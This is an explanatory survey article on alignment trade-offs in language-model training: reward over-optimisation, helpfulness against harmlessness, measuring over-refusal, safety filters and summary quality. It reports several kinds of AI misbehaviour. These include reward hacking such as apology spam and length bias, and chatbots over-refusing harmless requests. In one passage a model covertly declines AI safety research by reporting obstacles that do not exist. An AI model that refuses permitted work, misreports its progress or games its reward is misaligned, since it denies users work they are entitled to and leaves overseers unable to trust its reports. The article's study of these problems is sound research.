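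One paper describes reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developer wanted, as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". It also predicts that the problem will get worse as systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can add a new quality to check. If each tool and each pair adds one, 10 tools bring 55 qualities and 20 tools bring 210. The paper proposes experiments but reports none.

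A single score can reward several qualities at once. The sum of all three square roots is one number, and it is highest at (3, 3, 3), so the harm in this example comes from leaving one quality out of the sum. This contradicts one of their arguments, that a reward model with one output gives feedback on only one quality, however complex the model is. That argument would make every scalar reward defective.

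### Over-optimising a learned reward

Training can also damage a quality that the reward includes, if the measure of that quality stops tracking it once the model optimises for the measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of people and called its score the *gold* reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller *proxy* reward models on most of them. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

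The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data improved the gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on it as stopping earlier, although they warned that this might depend on their settings.

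Random errors in the proxy do not easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the errors are independent of the gold reward, and errors and gold reward follow bell curves with the same spread, the gold score should still rise, but only half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors must have a different distribution or something else caused the fall, such as a proxy that fails on unusual responses.

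Some errors are systematic. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, so the policy kept apologising and training collapsed. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, argues that developers can correct biased feedback by collecting more comparisons on the prompts where the bias occurs. The paper's proof assumes that each label shows whether the annotator picked the better response, but real labels show only which response the annotator picked. Where annotators usually prefer the wrong response, more of the same comparisons cannot expose the bias.

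Later work found similar declines with other methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO also gets worse at high KL divergence, even though it has no separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. The survey also reports that reward models that reason before giving a verdict do better on validation tests, but often do worse than other reward models when a policy trains against them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works like early stopping.

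Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the picture. In their model, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. More data helps slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

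Aouad and colleagues tested the role of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, their formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so that result hardly favours either. The difference in fit was clearer for the larger proxies. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so they could not see what happens when training changes the responses.

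A KL limit may also be a poor safeguard against losing a specific quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on legal reasoning. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers went from correct to incorrect and only 4 went the other way. Responses also gained citations and legal jargon, and grew by an average of 86 words. The decline started early, with accuracy on a smaller test falling from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. That figure may be an average per token, in which case the divergence over whole responses was much larger. Gao and colleagues had warned that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

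### What the qualities share in a language model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires a resource that training can take from one quality and give to another. Response length is the most literal candidate for this resource. In a 50-word summary, each word about one fact leaves less room for others. Without a word limit, the model can write more, but this makes the response less concise. The legal model's accuracy fell after training even though it had more room for correct reasoning than before.

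Training that makes some responses more common makes others rarer. A quality the reward leaves out declines on average only if the responses that become more common are worse on it than those that become rarer. If the quality's scores are independent of the reward in the starting model, the optimal policy under a KL penalty leaves the quality's average unchanged.

The KL budget works similarly. Suppose scores on three qualities follow independent bell curves in the starting model, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer allows a KL divergence of 6, about as much as best-of-1,000 sampling uses. The squares of the three gains can then add up to at most 12. If the reward counts all three qualities equally, each rises by 2 points. If it counts only two, those rise by about 2.4 points each, and the third stays where it started, missing the 2-point gain it would otherwise have had.

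A quality the reward leaves out declines if it conflicts with the rewarded qualities, as the covariance law from the previous section implies. In this example, it falls by about 2 points if its correlation with each of the two rewarded qualities is −0.4, and rises by the same amount if the correlation is +0.4.

Economists call two tasks *substitutes* if putting effort into one makes the other harder, and *complements* if it makes the other easier (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, 2026). Accuracy and clarity were complements in Lu and Jiang's maths experiment, where training on accuracy alone also improved clarity. The theorem does not cover cases like this, because the model could not have raised accuracy further just by giving up clarity.

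Even a partial benefit to the omitted quality can let the true value rise. In the example with nine units, suppose every unit spent on the first quality also adds half a unit to the omitted one. Moving the split from (3, 3, 3) to (4.5, 4.5, 0) then cuts the omitted quality from 4.5 units to 2.25 but raises the true value from 5.59 to 5.74. A reward that counted all three qualities could reach 5.94. This agrees with Wang and Huang, who accept that omitted qualities can "free-ride" on rewarded ones but expect some neglect to remain unless the link is perfect.

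Two qualities can also stop improving together as training continues. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a reward *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that if a policy can choose actions at random with any probabilities, only trivial cases qualify, such as a constant reward. Simplifying the reward by leaving terms out usually doesn't avoid this problem.

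Suppose the reward for the painkiller replies counts only helpfulness, while the true value is helpfulness plus harmlessness. Moving from the refusal (helpfulness 2, harmlessness 9) to the answer with a warning (7 and 7) raises the true value from 11 to 14. Moving to the full answer (9 and 4) raises the reward again but lowers the true value to 13. Skalse and colleagues also show that useful unhackable rewards exist for limited sets of policies. If the starting model could give only the refusal or the answer with a warning, rewarding helpfulness alone would always improve the true value.

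## Helpfulness against harmlessness

Developers usually include both helpfulness and harmlessness in a chatbot's reward, but training can still sacrifice one for the other. Which one suffers depends on the preference comparisons, the training prompts, and which objective is easier to satisfy.

### When refusing was the easy way to score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case in which training for harmlessness made chatbots less helpful. A team at Anthropic collected the comparisons behind the HH-RLHF dataset and used them to train chatbots with up to 52 billion parameters. Early in the project, many of these chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure.

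To find the cause, Bai and colleagues compared a chatbot's reward scores during training with the scores of the replies in their data. The chatbot scored about as high as the best replies on *red-teaming* prompts, where people try to provoke harmful answers, but still in the ordinary range on helpfulness prompts. They concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

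They think harmlessness was easier to learn. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on any red-teaming prompt, so the model only has to recognise a harmful request. A helpful answer takes knowledge and skill, and has to be different for every question. The number of comparisons would have suggested the opposite result, since their main dataset had about 96,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, although the mix may have been different at that early stage.

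The data collection method made the problem worse. At each turn of a conversation, a crowdworker chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply in the helpfulness task, but in the red-teaming task they chose the *more harmful* one, because the researchers wanted to explore how badly the models could behave. Red-teaming conversations therefore got worse as they went on, and the reply that counted as better was often just the less harmful of two bad ones.

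This data showed the model what to avoid but contained few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. A reward model trained on few such replies has little basis for scoring them above a flat refusal. Changing the instructions was not straightforward, because some crowdworkers got confused and made mistakes when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and also pick the least harmful reply.

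Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The mix of prompts therefore acts as another implicit weight between helpfulness and harmlessness. But changing the mix didn't supply the missing examples of good replies to harmful requests, and later models still showed traces of the exaggerated style. They planned to collect new data in which crowdworkers would choose the best possible reply.

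Chatbots trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than chatbots trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which were still very helpful. The same conflict appeared in the reward models. Those trained only on helpfulness comparisons did significantly worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa.

Mixing two kinds of data does not always cause such a conflict. When Bai and colleagues combined their comparisons with a summarization dataset, large reward models did as well on each as models trained on it alone. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also shrank as the models grew. Weighting harmlessness ten times as heavily reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at telling reasonable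 requests from harmful ones. If so, part of the conflict comes from models mistaking one kind of request for the other.

### What happens as developers add safety data

*Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between a "truly safe" model and an "over safe" one with two similar drug names, acetaminophen (a common painkiller) and acetomorphine (heroin). A truly safe model can tell the drugs apart, while an over-safe model may refuse to discuss either.

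Tan and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, describe how the results of DPO depend on the training data. A model trained only on helpfulness data gave unsafe replies to harmful requests, such as one about homemade explosives. A model trained only on safety data struggled to explain the greenhouse effect. A model trained on a simple mix of the two was unreliable in both helpfulness and safety. They show these results through examples, without scores, but their main experiments measure the effect of mixing in more detail.

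They trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, on about 260,000 general examples mixed with varying amounts of safety data. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's replies to harmful prompts were harmless. The safety scores below are the share of harmless replies on Bal-Safe, a set of 10,000 difficult prompts from the company's search app. The general scores are averages over a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming.

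| Training | Llama3-8B safety | Llama3-8B general | Qwen2-7B safety | Qwen2-7B general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.538 | 0.673 | 0.545 | 0.795 |
| DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 0.709 | 0.673 | 0.699 | 0.793 |
| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 0.776 | 0.598 | 0.766 | 0.710 |
| Tan and colleagues' method, 14,000 safety examples | 0.902 | 0.679 | 0.908 | 0.804 |

With DPO, the first 20,000 safety examples raised safety by 15 to 17 points and barely lowered the general score. The next 40,000 added less than 7 points and lowered the general score by about 8. A developer who looked only at results from the largest dataset would conclude that improving safety requires a large drop in the general score, although most of the improvement came before that drop.

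Tan and colleagues call the general score "helpfulness", but a drop in it is a loss of capability. None of the dozen tests was designed to check whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. A model would lose points on exam questions whether it refused to answer them or had forgotten the answers.

### Three types of harmful data

To get more safety from fewer examples, Tan and colleagues divided harmful prompts into three types:

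- *Explicit* harmful data mentions something prohibited, such as a racial slur or an illegal drug, without any malicious intent.
- *Implicit* harmful data has a malicious intent but no prohibited content, as with an insult or an attempt to lure the model into bad behaviour.
- *Mixed* data has both.

As they added safety data, the score on implicit prompts rose quickly and then levelled off, while the score on explicit prompts kept rising slowly. Their explanation is that a few thousand examples can teach a model how to respond to malicious intent, but recognising prohibited things takes knowledge. One of their examples is a user who wants to try the drug phenazepam because it has good reviews online. A model without knowledge of the drug might treat it as an ordinary medicine and recommend taking it daily.

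They settled on 10,000 explicit, 3,000 implicit and 1,000 mixed examples, but no training method they tried raised the score on explicit prompts above 0.9. Letting the model look up information and check its own answers raised that score from 0.729 to 0.901, while the general score stayed at about 0.80. This supports their view that the model lacked knowledge, but the gain may be partly due to the self-checking, since they made both changes together.

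### Separating the data from the loss

On Llama3-8B, the new method reached a safety score of 0.902 with 14,000 safety examples, while DPO reached 0.776 with 60,000. The method changes both the data and the DPO loss, so this comparison can't show which change mattered.

The new loss trains on selected tokens instead of whole replies. A reward model scores each token, and training uses only the tokens that score above a baseline in the preferred reply and below it in the rejected one. Suppose a rejected answer about painkillers opens with a useful sentence about the daily limit and then explains how to take a dangerous dose. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of the whole answer relative to the preferred one. If the reward model scores the tokens correctly, the new loss should mainly lower the probability of the dangerous part.

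Tan and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Qwen2-7B:

| Training | Safety | General |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 0.766 | 0.710 |
| DPO, 14,000 selected examples | 0.753 | 0.803 |
| New loss, same 14,000 examples | 0.902 | 0.804 |

With ordinary DPO, the selected data was about as good for safety as the dataset four times its size, and it avoided the 9-point drop in general ability. The new loss then raised safety by 15 points without reducing general ability. Adding the token filter to PPO brought similar gains (from 0.765 to 0.913), as did adding it to a method that trains on the best of several sampled replies (from 0.743 to 0.907).

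The effect of selection is less certain than the effect of the loss, because the selected dataset was also smaller. Training on 14,000 randomly chosen safety examples would have separated the effect of size from that of selection. In the closest available comparison, DPO scored 5 points lower on safety with 20,000 examples than with the 14,000 selected ones, which suggests that selection helps.

The safety gain also may not generalise fully. On two public test sets, Llama3-8B was slightly safer after DPO with 60,000 examples than after the new method, scoring 0.993 against 0.982 on BeaverTails and 0.952 against 0.935 on prompts from WildChat. The new method's large advantage appears only on Bal-Safe, which the team has not released. On Qwen2-7B, the new loss also gained more on Bal-Safe (15 points) than on separate tests of explicit, implicit and mixed prompts (2, 6 and 9 points), and the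 paper does not explain why.

The definition of safety is a bigger problem. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what happened in Beijing in the 1980s. The "safe" answer leaves out a political event of 1989, whose name the paper masks, and the "unsafe" answer mentions it. In another, a user afraid of a stranger taking drugs asks how to stay safe, but describes the stranger with a racial slur. The "safe" answer is "Sorry, I cannot help you with that." Many people would call both "safe" answers over-refusal, so some of the improvement in the safety score may be a loss of helpfulness.

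Tan and colleagues report that models trained with the new loss more often corrected the user or suggested an alternative instead of just refusing. Safe RLHF and GAPO, covered in a later section, try to reduce the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by handling the two objectives separately.

### How to measure over-refusal

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. To detect over-refusal, a test also needs harmless requests, preferably on the same subjects. The table shows why, using invented models and numbers. Its last column averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with twice as much weight on the first.

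| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 67 |
| Cautious | 98% | 40% | 85 |
| Selective | 90% | 2% | 93 |

The useless model ranks first and the selective one last when only harmful requests are scored. The weighted score reverses the order, but someone has to choose the weights, and a large enough weight on refusals would put the useless model first again.

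Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an independent index of this kind in December, which combines five evaluations, pairs harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm, and gives more weight to refusing the harmful ones. The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out topics such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where much depends on context. Helpfulness and harmlessness are especially likely to conflict in these areas, so a good score on the index is only weak evidence of how a model handles them.

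Some requests are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person could be planning a celebration or building a bomb. A test that labels this request harmless penalises any refusal, while one that labels it harmful may penalise even a cautious partial answer. OpenAI's safe-completion training, described in a later section, aims for that kind of partial answer.

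Results also depend heavily on which harmless requests a test contains. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist attacks by giving them 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", instead of examples of harmful requests. Before this training, six kinds of attack on Llama 3 succeeded 12% to 27% of the time. Afterwards, none succeeded more than 6% of the time. The model lost less than two points on general knowledge and school maths, and its score on ordinary harmless requests stayed at 99%.

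The model trained with this method refused 97.3% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful. With an older method that trains on actual refusals, the rate was 99.6%. Le and colleagues present the difference as better calibration between safety and helpfulness, but a model that refuses 97% of these prompts hardly distinguishes them from harmful ones. They do not report how often the original model refused, so it is unclear how much of this the training caused. The result shows that a model can keep its scores on general tests, like those Tan and colleagues used, and still refuse nearly every harmless request that sounds dangerous.

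The test procedure can create refusals too. Gupta's *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* tested four models on 400 vague, contradictory or nonsensical prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, at first seemed to refuse ambiguous prompts in long runs. The pattern came from sending the prompts one after another in the same session, not from a stable property of the model. Gupta also counted requests for clarification separately from final refusals. Neither point is specific to harmful requests, but both matter for over-refusal tests, where asking about the user's purpose may be the best reply.

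A count of refusals also misses tasks that a model avoids without openly refusing. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra sometimes failed to do AI safety research that it had identified as unsafe. It reported obstacles that did not exist or dropped approaches that worked, without telling the researchers that it was declining. In OpenAI's tests, the model completed 10% of hidden checklist items in safety research tasks, compared with 16% in tasks about basic capabilities.

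OpenAI also found an automated grader that rated hidden refusals above open ones, and suspects that safety training accidentally rewarded them. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was deliberately sabotaging research. A test that detects refusals by phrases such as "I can't help with that" would count these hidden refusals as compliance, making the model seem more helpful than it was.

### Whether both have improved in 2026

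The system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models include separate tests on harmful and harmless requests. The score for harmful requests is the share of replies that were harmless, which can be careful answers as well as refusals. Anthropic reported a score of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, up from 97.27% for Opus 4.

The clearest comparison from 2026 is between Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, gives these results:

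| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

Mythos Preview was less harmless on average than the older Opus 4.6, but nearly all of the decline came from requests about illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of these, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. On other topics, it was about as harmless as Opus 4.6. The lower average could therefore be mistaken for a general loss of harmlessness in exchange for helpfulness.

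Even a difference of 0.65 percentage points in over-refusal matters because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, the model refuses all of those, and it refuses harmless requests as often as in the test. About 88% of its refusals would be mistakes at an over-refusal rate of 0.71%, compared with about 37% at 0.06%.

Changes to the tests make it hard to track progress over time. The category for illegal and controlled substances was new in the Mythos Preview card, and Anthropic had also split self-harm and disordered eating into separate tests and merged two child safety categories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 had already introduced new, harder tests of the model's safeguards. The scores of 98.76% for Opus 4.1 and 99.27% for Opus 4.6 therefore do not show that harmlessness improved by half a point. If earlier models were just as weak on questions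 about drugs, the earlier tests could have missed that weakness.

Other cards from 2026 give a mixed picture:

- In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 generally did as well as or better than Opus 4.7 in tests that included harmful requests, mental health and child safety.
- In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.
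- In July, Anthropic described Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on safeguards overall, with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Both kinds of error are now rare in Anthropic's general tests, so a model can do well on both objectives. But the cards do not show steady improvement on both. Mythos Preview became more helpful but less harmless on one topic, and Sonnet 5 became less helpful in cybersecurity as it became more harmless there.

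These are also a developer's tests of its own models, and the models may behave differently in real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

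### Refusals that come from a filter

Some refusals come from a separate classifier that blocks the request, rather than from the chatbot's own training. In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested a simple version that measured how far a model's internal activations on a prompt lay from its activations on ordinary helpfulness prompts. Given one harmful and one ordinary prompt, the best version rated the harmful one as more unusual about 85% of the time, without having seen any harmful examples. With ten harmful examples, this rose to 94%. A developer using such a filter still has to choose a threshold, and a stricter one blocks more harmless requests.

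*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced two products built on the same model, with stronger filters on Fable. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the filters cautiously and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

Because the two products share a model, any difference in their performance comes from the filters, not the training. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, points to a 5.1-point gap between their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity filters, although, according to paddo, the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The filters made Fable less helpful to its users here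 without making the underlying model any less helpful.

In the system card for these models, Anthropic accepted that the filters would still block some harmless requests. Fable 5.1's filters were more accurate than Fable 5's had been at launch, but they were still more likely to block a request than Opus 5's. Filters also affect independent comparisons. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters, so a gap between the two groups could come from filters, training or both.

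Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement of one model with two levels of protection. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, better filters made the product more helpful without making it less safe. But the 55% covers all blocked requests, so it does not show how many of the requests that now get through are harmless.

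## Completeness against conciseness

A good summary covers what matters in a document and leaves out everything else. Song's survey gives the conflict between these two aims as an example of the alignment tax, citing an experiment with 125,000 summaries. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, which describes the experiment, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured both aims using *key facts*, short statements that each contain one important piece of information. *Completeness* is the share of a document's key facts that the summary includes. *Conciseness* is the share of the summary's sentences that carry at least one key fact.

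### When an extra sentence costs conciseness

Suppose a document has ten key facts. A summary covers six of them in three sentences and adds a fourth sentence of background, so its completeness is 0.6 and its conciseness is 0.75. Each sentence has 20 words. The table shows the effect of adding a fifth sentence. Its last column gives a stricter measure of conciseness, the share of the summary's words needed to state its key facts.

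| Fifth sentence | Completeness | Conciseness by sentences | Conciseness by words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A new key fact in 20 words | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A new key fact in 8 words, plus 12 words of filler | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| A repeated key fact | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| More background | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Song and colleagues define conciseness in a way that doesn't make it conflict with completeness. Adding a sentence with a new key fact never lowers conciseness, and a summary with all ten facts and no other sentences would score 1 on both measures. The definition is lenient, though, because a sentence that repeats a fact or surrounds it with filler also raises conciseness.

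Completeness and conciseness conflict when the model cannot reliably identify the key facts. If the fifth sentence has a probability $p$ of containing a new key fact and is otherwise background, expected completeness rises by $0.1p$ and expected conciseness becomes $(3+p)/5$, which is lower than before whenever $p$ is below 0.75. At $p = 0.5$, the summary gains 0.05 on completeness and loses 0.05 on conciseness. The conflict is smaller for a model that is better at identifying key facts. If conciseness is measured only by length, as in Lu and Jiang's experiments, every extra sentence lowers the conciseness score.

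### Four kinds of feedback

Song and colleagues took 2,000 documents from each of seven sources, including news, medical papers, interviews and meetings. Thirteen models summarised them, from older systems such as BART to GPT-4 Turbo. After the team removed failed cases and overlong documents, 125,000 document-summary pairs remained. Language models then judged the summaries in four ways:

- A small judge, Llama3-8B, gave one overall score from 1 to 5.
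- A larger judge, Llama3-70B, gave one overall score from 1 to 5.
- The larger judge gave three scores from 1 to 5, for completeness, conciseness and *faithfulness*, which means agreement with the document.
- The larger judge checked individual sentences and key facts, which gave three percentages. Faithfulness was the share of sentences without a factual error.

For each kind of feedback, the team built 92,000 training pairs. In each pair, the chosen summary scored at least 4 out of 5, or 80%, and the rejected summary of the same document scored at least one point, or 20 percentage points, lower. They trained a separate copy of Llama3-8B on each set with DPO. The second column below shows how well each kind of feedback correlated with human scores of individual summaries.

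| Feedback | Correlation with people | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 |
| One score, small judge | 0.36 | 0.836 | 0.594 | 0.453 | 0.628 |
| One score, larger judge | 0.47 | 0.878 | 0.595 | 0.514 | 0.662 |
| Three scores, larger judge | 0.59 | 0.889 | 0.581 | 0.516 | 0.662 |
| Three percentages, larger judge | 0.65 | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 |

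Asking the larger judge for three coarse scores instead of one made no difference to the average, and completeness ended slightly below where it had started. The percentages improved all three qualities. Song and colleagues averaged the three percentages with equal weights before choosing the pairs, so DPO still learned from a single number per summary, and the improvement came from how the judge arrived at that number.

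The makeup of the pairs partly explains this. On the coarse scale, the larger judge rarely scored a modern language model's summary below 4, so older systems had written 74% to 81% of the rejected summaries. A model can tell the summaries in such pairs apart by recognizing the style of a modern language model, which Llama3-8B had already learned. With percentage scores, modern language models had written 69% of the rejected summaries, so DPO had to learn from differences between good and bad modern summaries.

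The table probably overstates the advantage of the percentages, because the same judge and checking procedure produced both the training feedback and the test scores. When GPT-4o replaced Llama3-70B as the test judge, the gains were similar for completeness (0.526 to 0.567) and conciseness (0.439 to 0.638) and smaller for faithfulness (0.864 to 0.901). Human annotators also checked summaries of 70 documents:

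| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B before DPO | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.784 |
| After DPO, one score from the larger judge | 0.947 | 0.675 | 0.840 |
| After DPO, three scores | 0.925 | 0.664 | 0.869 |
| After DPO, three percentages | 0.980 | 0.697 | 0.959 |
| Llama3-70B before DPO | 0.953 | 0.659 | 0.792 |

The model trained on percentages did best on all three qualities, ahead of an untrained model nearly ten times its size. But the annotators used the same definitions as the automatic judge, so a summary that repeated itself would still have counted as concise.

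The annotators rated the original model's conciseness at 0.784, while the automatic judge rated it at 0.450, most likely because they used different lists of key facts. The annotators used lists that people had written for an earlier dataset, while the automatic test extracted key facts from each document's reference summary. Reference summaries can be so short that almost any other summary looks padded by comparison. In the training data, those for the how-to articles average 7 words and 1.4 key facts, and those for the interviews average 14 words and 2.6 key facts.

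### Training on one quality at a time

Song and colleagues also chose pairs by each percentage alone. The last column below is calculated from their scores.

| Pairs chosen by | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 |
| Faithfulness | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 | 0.735 |
| Completeness | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
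| Conciseness | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 | 0.754 |
| Average of all three | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 |

Training on conciseness raised it by 44 points and lowered completeness by 9. Training on completeness raised it by only 6 points and lowered conciseness by 1. Conciseness was much easier to improve, but training on it caused nearly all of the damage. Choosing pairs by the average achieved about half of the available gain in each objective.

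Training on faithfulness alone raised conciseness by 24 points. A model can avoid factual errors by leaving out doubtful sentences, some of which may have been padding, but this can also hurt completeness. *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on revising summaries, gives the example of deleting a whole sentence to fix a small error, which also removes any key facts in it. Replacing only the wrong phrase would keep those facts.

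The model trained on conciseness has the highest average, although it leaves out half of the key facts. A developer choosing by the average would pick it over the model trained on the average. Because the two qualities have equal weights, a large gain in conciseness, the easier one, makes up for a smaller loss in completeness. DPO did not push the model trained on the average as far towards conciseness, perhaps because it learns from pairs of existing summaries and does not maximise the average directly.

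The balance also depended on the training method. With the same feedback, KTO, which learns from summaries labelled good or bad instead of from pairs, reached an average of 0.730, close to DPO's 0.735. However, conciseness rose to 0.788 while faithfulness fell to 0.809, below its starting level. PPO, with a reward model fitted to the DPO pairs, left all three qualities worse than before training. Song and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the reward model and the larger judge, which had a correlation of only 0.78. Imitating the best-scoring summary of each document improved faithfulness and conciseness but lowered completeness from 0.583 to 0.551.

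More data mostly helped conciseness. As the number of DPO training pairs grew from 13,000 to 92,000, conciseness rose from 0.594 to 0.659, while completeness barely changed, from 0.613 to 0.614. Training on the percentages also improved all three qualities in Llama3-70B and in Google's much smaller Gemma-2B, so the result doesn't depend on a single starting model.

### Why longer responses win comparisons

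Song and colleagues' judge had to check every sentence for padding. Ordinary comparisons don't require this check, and annotators and automated judges often favour the longer response. This preference is called *length bias* when it goes beyond what the content justifies. It is hard to isolate because longer responses often contain more key facts.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of RLHF's apparent success was due to response length. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). Language models, used in place of human judges, then compared the trained models' responses with those of the starting models.

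| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

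The preference data favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores depended heavily on length. The models learned little from most pairs. The longer response had won in most of the pairs they predicted confidently, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually picked the longer one.

Training then amplifies the bias. Under Bradley-Terry, a 55.7% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.23. If the reward model had learned only length, the exact solution with Singhal and colleagues' penalty of $\beta=0.04$ would make the longer of two otherwise equally likely responses about 300 times as likely as the shorter.

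When responses were compared within 20-token length bands, to separate length from other improvements, almost none of the reward gain on WebGPT remained. About half remained on Stack, possibly because its responses were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

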